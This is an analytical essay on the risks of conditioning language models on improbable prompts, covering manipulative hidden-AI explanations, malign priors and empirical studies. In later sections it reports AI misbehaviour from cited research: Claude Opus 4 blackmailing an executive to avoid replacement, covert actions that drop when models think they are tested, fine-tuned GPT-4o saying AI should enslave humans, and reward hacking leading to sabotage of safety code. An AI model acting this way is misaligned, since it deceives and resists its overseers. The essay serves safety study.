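Suppose the chance of a solution is one in a billion if the field is as we know it, and the chance of a solution from a hidden AI is one in 100 million. Given that a solution appears, the probability that it came from the AI is 91%. Now suppose there is also one chance in 100,000 that the field is secretly a decade ahead, in which case a solution has one chance in 100. This adds a one in 10 million chance of a solution, a hundred times the chance from the field as we know it, and the AI's share falls to 9%.

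The suggestion works only if the model assigns such backgrounds a non-negligible probability. A model trained on the field's recent papers and discussions would assign little probability to a secret ten-year lead, and a prompt that described the present in detail would lower it further. Hubinger and colleagues mention the suggestion only as a possibility.

### Lucassen's comparison

Even above the floor there is some risk of manipulation, and a user has to decide whether to accept it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* offers a way to do this. Lucassen calls a world natural if it contains no manipulative AI. Let n be the probability that the model predicts a natural world when no condition is imposed, and c the probability that the condition comes about in a natural world. He assumes that a manipulative AI would always bring the condition about. The joint probabilities are then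 nc for a natural world and 1 − n for a manipulated one, which gives

$$P(\text{natural} \mid E) = \frac{nc}{nc + 1 - n}.$$

Before conditioning, the odds of manipulation are (1 − n)/n. After conditioning on an event with natural probability c, they are (1 − n)/(nc), which is larger by a factor of 1/c.

Lucassen applies the formula to a plan for solving alignment. People can carry out the plan themselves, in which case it succeeds with probability c, or they can condition the model on its success and copy the resulting research. He assumes that our own world is natural, that a natural simulation always provides a working solution, and that a manipulated one is fatal. Simulating is then better if

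$$\frac{nc}{nc + 1 - n} > c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad n > \frac{1}{2 - c}.$$

The threshold is close to one half for a plan that is almost sure to fail. For a plan that is sure to work, the threshold is 1, so simulation never helps. If n = 0.9 and c = 0.09, the threshold is about 0.52. Simulating then succeeds with probability 0.081/0.181, or about 0.45, compared with 0.09 for acting directly.

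A plan with c = 0.09 might consist of an easy step with a 90% chance of success and a hard one with a 10% chance. Lucassen's formulas for simulating some or all of such a plan give the following results when n = 0.9.

| Strategy | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Simulate both steps together | 44.8% |
| Carry out the easy step, simulate the hard one | 42.6% |
| Simulate each step separately | 42.2% |
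| Carry out both steps | 9.0% |
| Simulate the easy step, carry out the hard one | 8.9% |

Simulating both steps together is always better than carrying out one and simulating the other. But when both steps are unlikely to succeed, simulating them separately is better, because each simulation conditions on a less unlikely event. If each step has a 1% chance, one joint simulation succeeds 0.09% of the time and two separate ones succeed 0.7% of the time. These figures assume the separate risks are independent. Lucassen thinks they would look correlated to us, since the model's probability that a manipulative AI exists may be much closer to 0 or 1 than ours. Several simulations would then add less risk than if the risks were independent, though an AI that hid its traces could keep the model's probability away from 0 and 1.

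The comparison can favor simulation even when manipulation is almost certain. If n = 0.9 and c is one in a million, simulating succeeds nine times as often as acting directly, but the output is manipulated more than 99.999% of the time. The formula counts only successes and ignores how bad each failure is. A plan that fails in the real world may leave people free to try another, whereas a manipulated simulation is assumed to end everything.

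Another of Lucassen's rules is never to impose a condition whose natural probability is below the odds of manipulation multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. If the odds of manipulation are 1 to 9 and the alternative has a 9% chance of success, the limit is about one in 91. He adds that even approaching this limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. The "Patient Research" prompt describes two thousand years of stable global policy, and the probability of that is presumably far below the limit.

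### Can the AI anticipate the condition?

The factor 1/c applies if a manipulative AI would know what people will condition on and would almost certainly bring it about. In a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn noted that much depends on this assumption. If the AI has to guess and succeeds with probability p, conditioning multiplies the odds of manipulation by p/c instead, which could be less than 1.

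He suggested reducing p by choosing the condition at random. Someone could draw one of 10 equally good conditions, so the AI could at best prepare for one and be right a tenth of the time. There might even be 1,000 different weather patterns that would each push politics in a useful direction.

Lucassen replied with small examples. Conditioning on a helpful event with a natural probability of 1/4 multiplies the odds of manipulation by 4. If the user picks one of four such events at random, the AI guesses the right one a quarter of the time, so the odds don't change. But Lucassen assumes the events are mutually exclusive, so one of them would have happened anyway, and the user could have had the same benefit without conditioning. If the four events have a probability of 1/8 each, picking one at random doubles the odds of manipulation, and so does conditioning on "one of these four events happens",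 which has a probability of 1/2.

The same holds for any number k of mutually exclusive events that each have natural probability c. Drawing one at random multiplies the odds by (1/k)/c, or 1/(kc). Here kc is the probability that one of the k events occurs. For 1,000 weather patterns with a probability of one in a million each, both methods give a factor of 1,000. If the events can occur together, the AI may be able to stage several at once, and randomising helps even less.

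Jermyn accepted the point and concluded that one should use the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomisation, since it might help in more complicated situations.

This exchange leaves open how large p is without randomisation. For p to be high, an AI must know that people in other possible worlds will consult a predictive model, be able to work out what they will ask for, and think it worthwhile to arrange its own world to match. Lucassen lists possible motives. For example, the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation, or hope to gain influence in worlds where it doesn't exist. Hubinger and colleagues reply that only some such AIs need to care about this. The danger then remains, but the floor depends on what fraction of them do. If only one such AI in 1,000 would stage the evidence, p is at most 0.001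 and the floor is 1,000 times lower. They acknowledge in a footnote that the floor falls in this way.

The AI would also not control most of the wording of a long prompt. If it foresaw a request for a verified alignment solution, but not the exact sentences, it would produce those sentences about as rarely as a natural world does. Their improbability would then cancel when the two explanations are compared, and only the features that the AI could foresee would make the AI explanation relatively more likely.

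### The dispute over malign priors

Jermyn and a commenter had already argued about hidden manipulators in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*. Jermyn guessed that if simulations were outlawed, the reason might be a powerful religion that distrusted computers. The commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a few years earlier and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people in our world would simulate it. The commenter argued that we assume our present is safe, but a future that gets little of its probability from our present must get most of it from other pasts, many of which may be dangerous.

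The commenter was drawing on an older argument by Paul Christiano about the Solomonoff prior. Like the idealised predictor that Chernov and colleagues studied, this prior favours simple sources of data, in this case short computer programs. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu argues that many of these programs will contain whole universes with agents in them. Some of the agents will want to influence anyone who uses the prior, and can do so by running simulations that match the user's observations up to an important moment and then diverge.

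Jermyn replied that a language model learns its prior from enormous amounts of data, and he saw no reason for it to favour short descriptions over what is likely in the world. He also asked why an AI would explain a strange world better than people happening to do something strange. Under Lucassen's later formula, the AI is the better explanation only if its prior odds, multiplied by p/c, exceed 1. Here c is the probability that people do the strange thing by chance, while the AI is assumed to do it on purpose.

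*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives a further reason to doubt that a trained model would resemble the Solomonoff prior. Training builds up a picture of the world one example at a time, rather than starting from all possible universes and eliminating those that fail. Each change has to keep the predictions good on the next example, which makes it difficult to reach a hypothesis in which an overseer is running the whole world as a simulation. The argument is plausible but informal, and it applies less well to a hidden AI within our own world, which science fiction and the alignment literature describe at length.

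The conclusion is disputed even for the idealised prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the supposed manipulators, who live inside programs, could neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the case without that prior. In its example, an AI that only makes predictions must predict whether humanity's president will look back with approval on fighting a war against aliens or on surrendering to their demands. The AI calculates that simulations of such decisive moments outnumber the real ones, and that most simulators would probably side with the aliens and reward surrender. It therefore predicts approval for surrender, although war would turn out better in the real world. This version requires a model that assigns a high probability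 to being simulated, whatever its prior. The post concedes that probably none of this matters in practice in the near or medium term.

The discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* bears more directly on trained models. The post is by someone who had come to find the argument more credible but still had many reservations. One participant defended a computable version of the Solomonoff prior by arguing that its total prediction error over all data has a fixed limit. Another answered that a hypothesis containing an agent with goals could predict accurately almost all the time and choose its few false predictions carefully, or reserve them for conditions that are unlikely ever to come up. A limit on total error would not rule out either strategy.

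This answer is consistent with the bounds derived earlier. It shows that good average predictions cannot rule out a malign hypothesis, but not that training would produce one.

### Worlds or local text

The hidden AI can take over only if the model predicts text by representing a world in which such an AI might exist. Hubinger and colleagues argue that capable models must represent the world to some extent, because what people write depends on their surroundings and a model of an isolated author would predict badly. They expect the model to represent the author's immediate environment in detail and more distant parts of the world only roughly, since the distant parts contribute less to predicting the next token.

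Jermyn made a similarly modest claim when a reader objected that no model could simulate two thousand years of history. He said he meant only that a model can predict observations as if they came from a simulation. He imagined a model that captured human thought in detail and included some basic physical facts, such as the fragility of human bodies, but did not represent individual cells.

This weakens the case for the hidden AI as a rival explanation. An AI that secretly steers world events is a remote cause of any particular document, and these models would represent remote causes least well. If a model continues a text mainly by its resemblance to other texts, a report of a research ban is more likely to activate patterns from science fiction or policy essays than an inference about who controls the world. Conditioning could still amplify a small error in the model's probabilities and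 make the continuation wrong, but explaining that mistake would not require a deceptive AI.

The result might not correspond to any coherent explanation. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* warned against assuming that the output comes from a simulated person who responds to new situations as a human would. A "superhuman alignment researcher" is a very new situation, where generalisation might fail in ways that do not resemble human thought. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* raises a similar concern about altered pasts, such as the history with aeroplanes but no industrial revolution. A model that predicts this history is sampling from an artificially narrow and improbable distribution, and Jermyn expected the effects to be unpredictable.

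A further premise is that users can condition only on observations. Bengio and colleagues propose a training method meant to remove this limit. Before training, they would rewrite the data as statements that are true or false, and mark most ordinary text as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time. They would use a separate form for factual statements, including direct measurements, proven theorems and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. A user could then condition on the hypothesis that a textbook's methods work, rather than on a report that they do. Fiction, sincere mistakes and staged evidence would no longer satisfy the condition.

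The proposal specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no complete algorithm. The model would also have to learn what a statement of fact means from data made up largely of claims, so it might confuse "this method works" with "every expert endorses this method". Even if it never confused the two, the hypothesis could be as improbable as any report, and conditioning on it could amplify the model's errors just as much.

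## What experiments on language models show

To measure amplification, researchers have to know the true distribution and compare the model's error under conditions of different rarity with its overall error. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so some researchers have built artificial languages whose probabilities they can compute. Others have looked in ordinary models for failures that the theory would predict. These failures are easier to find but harder to interpret, because a model that fails at a rare task may simply never have learned it.

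### Learned against known probabilities

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They treated its output as an artificial language, so they could compute the true probability of any sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences sampled from this language and compared the probabilities each model assigned to 500,000 new sentences with the true ones.

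The models underestimated most of the new sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average of ln(Q/P) over sentences drawn from P is −κ, which is negative for any imperfect model. The more informative result is that the models underestimated rarer sentences more severely. Rare sentences tend to be long, and small errors at each token add up. But LeBrun and colleagues found that the error on long sentences was larger than the average error per token multiplied by the sentence's length.

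The error fell and then levelled off for most of the distribution over the course of 30 million training sentences. After about five passes through the same million sentences, one model matched their true probabilities almost exactly, however rare they were, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences.

To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This gave them 15 million sequences, most of them garbled. The model overestimated the probability of the heavily edited ones, which agrees with the earlier point that log loss pushes an imperfect model to spread its probability too widely.

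Here Q/P is below one for good sentences and above one for garbled ones. Conditioning cancels an error only if it changes the probability of everything in E by the same factor, so it doesn't cancel this one. Suppose that under some condition, good sentences have 99% of the true probability and garbled ones have 1%. If the model makes the good sentences ten times too improbable and the garbled ones ten times too probable, its conditional distribution will be about half garbled. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because it measured the probabilities of whole sentences, not of continuations after rare openings. Its models were also tiny by current standards.

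In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) used a language small enough to list completely, consisting of the numbers from zero to two million written out in English words. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on a sample a tenth the size of the language, drawn from a chosen distribution, and tested its probability estimates for the rest. When all numbers were equally likely, each had a probability of one in two million, and the model's estimates were typically within about 9% of that. Rarity alone did not make the estimates inaccurate here, because the model could infer the probability of a number it had never seen from numbers with similar wording.

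It failed when the wording gave no clue. In one test the probability of a number depended on its remainder after division by 10, which the last word reveals, and the model learned the pattern well. In another it depended on the remainder after division by 3. The model didn't learn this at all and treated all numbers as about equally likely. (For distributions that a model gets badly wrong, the study's numerical scores are hard to interpret. They are half the mean squared log ratio, which is close to the relative entropy only when the model is nearly right.)

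In the failure with division by 3, the error after conditioning depends heavily on the condition chosen. The true probabilities of remainders 0, 1 and 2 were 33%, 62% and 4.5%, so a model that gives each a probability of one third has a total variation distance of 0.29 from the true distribution. If we condition on the number being one of three particular neighbours, P(E) is about one in 670,000, but the error is still 0.29. Conditioning on the remainder being 2 removes the error, because all the numbers left are equally likely.

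Another of the study's findings looks more like an error that conditioning would amplify. Even when every number was equally likely in training, the model gave too much probability to numbers that often occur inside longer ones, such as "ten" and above all "one". Only 28 of the two million numbers consist of a single word, so this bias barely affects the overall error. If "one" were ten times too probable and the other 27 had the correct probabilities, the total variation distance would be less than 0.000005. But given that the number is a single word, the model would assign "one" a probability of 27% instead of 3.6%. Ranga and colleagues did not compute such conditional distributions, though their setup would allow it.

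### Unlikely answers and rare tasks

Ordinary language models do worse on simple puzzles when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked models to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In another task, GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, and its accuracy ranged from 83% for likely answers to 2% for unlikely ones. Each task requires the same procedure whether the answer is likely or unlikely, so the answer's probability should not affect accuracy.

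McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it is as English) times the probability that it would produce this code. The second probability is zero for every wrong answer, so the prior does not matter. But a trained model will not get these zeros exactly right. Suppose it gives a wrong sentence a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the code. If that sentence is 100,000 times as likely in English as the right one, the model will favour it by 10 to 1.

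This has the form of amplification, with the coded message as the condition E. When the right sentence is less likely, P(E) is smaller, so a small amount of probability wrongly assigned to other sentences matters more. GPT-4's mistakes also seem to fit the theory. When the right answer said that names were "chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed". On sentences altered in this way, it produced the familiar version more often than the correct one.

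Some of these mistakes may be good predictions. The codes for "chanted" and "changed" differ by one letter, so someone who received this message from a friend might reasonably conclude that the friend had mistyped "changed". The answer was wrong because McCoy and colleagues asked for the literal decoding, but the model's distribution may not have been wrong.

The probability of the input had little or no effect in most of their tasks, as one would expect if the exact wording of a prompt mostly cancels. The exception was a task where models had to give the birthdays of public figures. Accuracy was much lower for improbable names, presumably because those dates appeared rarely or never in the training data.

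GPT-4 did much better on common versions of the task. It decoded at least half of the messages with letters shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places, but less than 3% with any other shift. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common, and a shift of 13 is a popular way to hide spoilers online. The prior cannot explain this difference, because the answers were no less likely for the other shifts. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 had not learned a general method for decoding shifts. A model without that skill has to rely mostly on the prior, so missing skill also produces errors that resemble amplification.

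#### Skill or prior

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, tried to separate the two explanations in Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one example the model correctly decoded a word letter by letter as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then answered "infield". The error evidently occurred only when the model wrote out the result.

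Researchers tried two remedies. One was to add the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The other was to fine-tune a single layer of the network on a few thousand examples. They then tested the fine-tuned network on answers that had not appeared in those examples.

| Task | Original accuracy | With the added words | With one layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
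| Decoding a shifted word | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Forming acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The added words contain no information about how to count or form acronyms, so the model must already have been able to do many of these tasks. For decoding, almost all the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is less convincing because 50 passes over thousands of examples could also teach the skill. Zhang and colleagues reply that fine-tuning helped much less on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where no answer is much more familiar than another. Fine-tuning therefore probably worked mainly by reducing the prior's influence, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the smaller gains.

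#### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the puzzles with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but the gap reappeared on harder examples, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy in decoding still depended on the probability of the answer, at 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers, even where its accuracy was high.

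Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models on two sets of probability exercises. Average accuracy was 96% on standard problems and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Disguising a problem's usual wording reduced performance by over 20%, plausibly because models can reproduce the published answer to a familiar puzzle. A disguised puzzle may also be harder to understand, so the drop doesn't show that a correct conditional distribution was distorted.

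The contrast is even larger for rare programming languages. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in languages invented as jokes or curiosities. Each prompt included the language's documentation. The best models solved every problem in Python. The table gives the best score in each language across all models and prompting methods.

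| Language | Public code repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Models did best in Befunge-98 among the five unusual languages, although Brainfuck has over twenty times as many repositories. Scores therefore do not follow rarity within this group. The five languages are also difficult by design. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, so even a simple calculation takes a long, unreadable program. Comparing these languages with Python therefore mixes the effects of rarity and difficulty. Three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

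In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let six coding agents edit files and run programs while they worked on the same kinds of problems in four of the languages. Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program, which lets an agent do most of the work in a language it handles well. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), an article on the results, GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The languages were as rare as before, so rarity alone cannot have caused the earlier failures.

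None of these studies measures amplification. The effect of an answer's likelihood on decoding fits amplification best, because models err towards familiar text and reminding them to ignore the prior reduces some of the errors. Missing skill is a simpler explanation for the failures on rare tasks.

### Contamination that a condition can remove

Contamination in the training data can affect even a model that has learned those data perfectly. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) study searching for a model's single most probable output, called the mode, instead of sampling. These searches often return something useless. In an exact search of a Chinese–English translation model, the mode was an empty text for 57.7% of the sentences. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, it was empty for 70.7% of prompts.

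Their explanation is that good outputs split their probability among many alternatives, while a fault may always produce the same text. Suppose a paper could have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples are replaced with one of ten bad texts, chosen at random. Each good abstract then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$ and each bad text has probability ε/10, so the bad texts are the most probable outputs unless ε is below about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion is bad, a user who samples from a perfect model will almost never see a bad text, but a search for the most probable output will always find one.

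Conditioning on length can remove the fault. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length, for lengths up to 12 tokens. When the length allowed a full sentence, the outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant. In one case the most probable translation overall was empty, but the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

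Here, conditioning removes the contaminant completely instead of amplifying it, because an empty text cannot have 12 tokens. Conditioning on length would not remove other types of contamination, such as a translation model sometimes copying its input, where the copy has a plausible length. Yoshida and colleagues point out that for long enough sentences, even a one-in-a-billion chance of copying would make the copy more probable than any single good translation.

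Conditioning on a rare event can also improve samples. In another example from the same paper, each word in a hypothetical collection of 100-word stories has a one in ten chance of being misspelt. A model that learns this collection perfectly will produce about ten misspellings per story. The probability that a story has none is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelt.) Conditioning on this event still recovers the distribution of clean stories exactly.

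LLaMA-7B also tended to repeat the prompt or produce fragments of typesetting code. These faults are harder to describe, so Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise good responses and used it to guide an approximate search. Human raters preferred the guided output 55% of the time and the ordinary search output 30.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the exact search results, because the classifier learned from general quality scores and could have improved the output in ways other than removing these faults.

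#### A planner that takes detours

Small errors can also accumulate in a quantity that the model was not directly trained to match. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to plan paths through a maze. They selected the training paths so that all travel distances within a certain range were equally common. The model's paths looked reasonable individually, but their distances were shifted upwards because the model made slight local errors, and a small detour usually makes a path longer.

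Nishi and colleagues tested this explanation by predicting the shift without using the trained model's paths. They replaced small pieces of the training paths with similar pieces from other paths, added some noise and measured the distances again. The resulting distribution closely matched the trained model's.

They then trained a version of the model that takes the desired distance as an input. This largely solved the problem in simple artificial tasks. In the maze, it only partly helped, and some distances became far too common. The requested distance has to be compatible with the start, the end and the walls, and the model still made local errors. Showing the model more paths of the underrepresented distances didn't help and sometimes made things worse.

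This study shows that a model can predict every local step nearly correctly and still get the probability of a larger event wrong. This matters for conditioning because users usually condition on larger events. The study doesn't test amplification by 1/P(E), because the distances in it were not rare.

### Conditions that models do not believe

When a prompt describes something improbable, a model may infer that the description is false. Hubinger and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when a model rejected newspaper articles with future dates. Later models' reasoning can include this inference explicitly, which makes it easier to observe.

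The most common suspicion is that the scenario is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

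A model's belief about whether it is being tested can change what it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in a fictional company where they could prevent their own replacement by blackmailing an executive. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else in the reasoning could have led to both. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested causation more directly by editing models' written reasoning to add or remove the idea of being tested. Models took fewer covert actions when the idea was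 present.

In these cases the competing explanation, that the scenario is a test, is usually true. An assistant that finds both news of its replacement and the means to prevent it in the same inbox is far more likely to be in an experiment than in a real office. This is an accurate takeover in the sense of the previous section. Adding realistic detail would make the test explanation less likely only if that detail were less likely in a test than in reality, and people who design tests add realistic detail too.

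Disbelief about the date is different because the model is wrong. *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025, and hilarity ensued* (TechCrunch, 2025) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it recent news articles, it accused him of faking them with AI. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and the model accepted the date after he did.

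This is a single anecdote, but the mistake is easy to explain. A model's training data contain no genuine articles from after the cutoff, but they contain fiction, forecasts and fakes with later dates. For a text drawn from the training distribution, "fake" would therefore be the right explanation of a later date. It becomes wrong once people use the model in a later year, because the true distribution has changed. The mistake therefore need not come from a small error that conditioning amplified. Training as a chat assistant may also have contributed, by teaching the model to resist false claims from users.

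### Training on unlikely text

A model fine-tuned on a surprising set of examples may do something similar to inferring who would have written them, although fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and conditioning does not.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with code that contains security holes, without mentioning them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. This broad change in behaviour after training on a narrow task became known as emergent misalignment.

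A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect.

In their work on the Assistant as a character, Marks and colleagues interpret such results as an inference about what kind of character would produce the examples. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious Assistant is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to insert a security hole without being asked. Seven independent examples would then make the malicious character ten times as likely as the well-meaning one. If the user asked for insecure code, a well-meaning Assistant would write it too, so the examples would provide almost no evidence of malice and the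 odds would barely change.

The calculation predicts the direction of both results but not their size. After 6,000 examples, a model that updated this way should assign nearly all its probability to a malicious Assistant, but the fine-tuned model still gave acceptable answers to most questions. This account also needs an explanation for why the model did not adopt a narrower character who writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful, because that character fits the examples equally well.

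Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) suggest an answer in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They trained models on bad medical advice and could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by penalising changes in behaviour on other topics. For a parameter change of the same size, a generally harmful model fitted the examples better than one that was harmful only in medicine. On this account, training produces broad misalignment because it is the easiest solution to find. The two explanations are compatible. The general solution may be easy to find because the model learned to represent malicious characters earlier in its training.

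Inoculation prompting uses the same effect. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English. When a model was trained on insecure code, a training prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the misalignment that the same training caused without that prompt.

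*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) tested the technique in more realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. A one-line change to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

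According to the inference reading, the added instruction works because it explains the bad behaviour in the examples without the model having to infer a bad character. Tan and colleagues make the more modest claim that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The model might also have learned to behave badly only when it sees the instruction, in which case any distinctive phrase could have some protective effect. Training with an irrelevant phrase of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

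These experiments fit the theory of competing explanations, but they do not measure amplification. Nobody knows what probability GPT-4o gave to a malicious Assistant before fine-tuning or what the correct probability would have been.

### What a direct test would look like

No published experiment appears to have varied P(E) under a known true distribution and measured how the conditional error changes. In a similar experiment, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025, *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*) showed models samples from a known distribution and asked about its joint and conditional probabilities. Because the samples were in the prompt, the answers measure how well a model reasons about data it is given, not how conditioning affects errors it acquired in training.

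Researchers could test this amplification directly by combining existing methods. They would write a program that generates short texts, each beginning with one of many labels, some with a probability of one in ten and others one in a million. What follows a label would depend on its spelling, according to a rule that a model trained on these texts could learn from the common labels and apply to the rare ones. If the language were as small as the one in Ranga and colleagues' study, the researchers could compute both the model's overall error and its error after each label. Dividing the error after a label by the overall error would give the actual amplification factor, which they could compare with the limit of 1/P(E).

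The main difficulty is that rarer labels also have fewer training examples. Training models on corpora of different sizes could separate the effect of rarity from the effect of having few examples. A label with a probability of one in a thousand occurs about 1,000 times in a million texts, and a label with a probability of one in a million occurs equally often in a billion. If the conditional error is the same in both cases, it depends on the number of examples rather than on rarity. The amplification factor could still be larger for the rarer label, because the larger corpus would have reduced the model's overall error.

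A second comparison would add random digits to the labels. This would make the exact prompt far less probable, but the error should stay about the same if the probabilities of irrelevant details cancel.

Finally, the researchers could add a known contaminant to the training data, with one text in 100,000 coming from a second program that always used the label in question but followed it with different text. If the model learned this mixture accurately, the second program should account for about 1% of the continuations when the label otherwise has a probability of one in a thousand, and about 99% when it has a probability of one in ten million. A smaller share would mean that the model had generalised from the common labels and partly ignored the contaminant. Real models may then be safer under rare conditions than the formula predicts.

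## Ways to limit the amplification

Until someone runs such an experiment, a user who needs an unlikely condition cannot rule out that an error will grow by nearly the full factor of 1/P(E). The user can look for a more probable condition, and a developer can train the model on more texts that satisfy the original one. They can also leave the distribution unchanged and either limit how strongly they select from it or check the output afterwards.

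### Asking for less

The easiest remedy is to drop every requirement that the user doesn't need. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen advises people to think in specifics when they plan but to condition on the broadest event that suffices. Imagining a particular AI treaty, with its signatories and budget, helps a user estimate how probable international cooperation is, but writing that treaty into the prompt excludes every other way countries might have cooperated. If the treaty has one chance in a million and cooperation of some kind has one in a thousand, conditioning on cooperation lowers the limit on amplification from a million to a thousand. Leaving out the city where the treaty was signed would achieve much less, because a detail like that mostly cancels.

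Some unnecessary requirements are easy to overlook. Lucassen points out that a user only needs someone in the predicted world to write a solution down, so the prompt shouldn't also require that anyone there puts it into practice in time. He also suggests using hindsight. If researchers once picked the worse of two approaches for trivial reasons, a world in which they picked the better one is fairly probable and may contain years of useful work.

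A broad condition also admits useless worlds, including those where countries cooperated and learned little. The user then has to sample more outputs and pick out the good ones, which is another kind of conditioning.

Hubinger and colleagues propose listing conditions in order of decreasing probability, measuring the quality of the output under each, and stopping once it no longer improves. If a model can't solve the alignment problem, a prompt announcing a full solution won't improve the output and makes an AI author more likely. They think careful conditioning might produce the best work that any group of people could do, but asking for something beyond the abilities of every conceivable human society practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI.

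The stopping rule works only if someone can judge the output. Quality might keep rising because a hidden AI has become the most likely author and the model predicts impressive writing from such an author. A user who followed the rule would then continue after it had become dangerous to do so.

A series of modest requests can also add up to an extreme one if the user pastes each answer into the next prompt as existing work. Jermyn rejected such a plan for this reason. Suppose each prompt asks for one more year of research. If a year's progress has one chance in 1,000 of existing already, and each further year is equally improbable given the one before, the probability is one in 1,000 for the second prompt, one in a million for the third and one in a billion for the fourth.

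The improbability comes from the false date. A single text that continues into a second year adds no new condition, because the model sampled the first year itself. But a longer predicted period gives people in the predicted world more time to build a dangerous AI. Lucassen thinks ten years might be fine but a thousand would probably end badly.

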